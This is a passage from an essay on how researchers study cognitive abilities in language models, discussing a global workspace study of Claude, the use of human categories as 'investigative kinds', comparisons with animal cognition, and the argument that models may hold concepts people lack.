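Most of the evidence comes from the company that makes Claude, though outsiders had some influence. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped to develop global workspace theory, write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the report changed partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face reproduced a small example on an open model, which helps to check the method but can't confirm the results for Claude.

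### Human abilities as a starting template

The workspace study shows how a human ability can guide research without becoming the standard. Gurnee and colleagues listed the properties of conscious access in people and tested for each one separately, so they could find some without finding the others. Millière and Rathkopf recommend this approach and borrow the philosopher Ali Boyle's term *investigative kinds* for categories used this way. They expect that revising these categories could eventually produce ones that suit models better.

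Voudouris and colleagues point out that psychology has already extended its categories in this way. Researchers began with humans and now describe learning, memory and decision-making in bees, octopuses and even slime moulds. This is a good reason to test by experiment whether a category fits, but it doesn't show that the category will fit a language model. These organisms also share an evolutionary history with us, which gives the analogy some support before any test. Language models don't, although they learn from what people have written.

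A template also affects what researchers find. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Xeno-Interpretability* that models may use distinctions for which people have no concept. Researchers could locate such a distinction, change it and measure the effect on behaviour without being able to say what it means. We don't yet know whether trained models contain any, but methods that start from human labels are poorly suited to finding them. For example, the search for a workspace started from words, so it could find only things that a word can describe.
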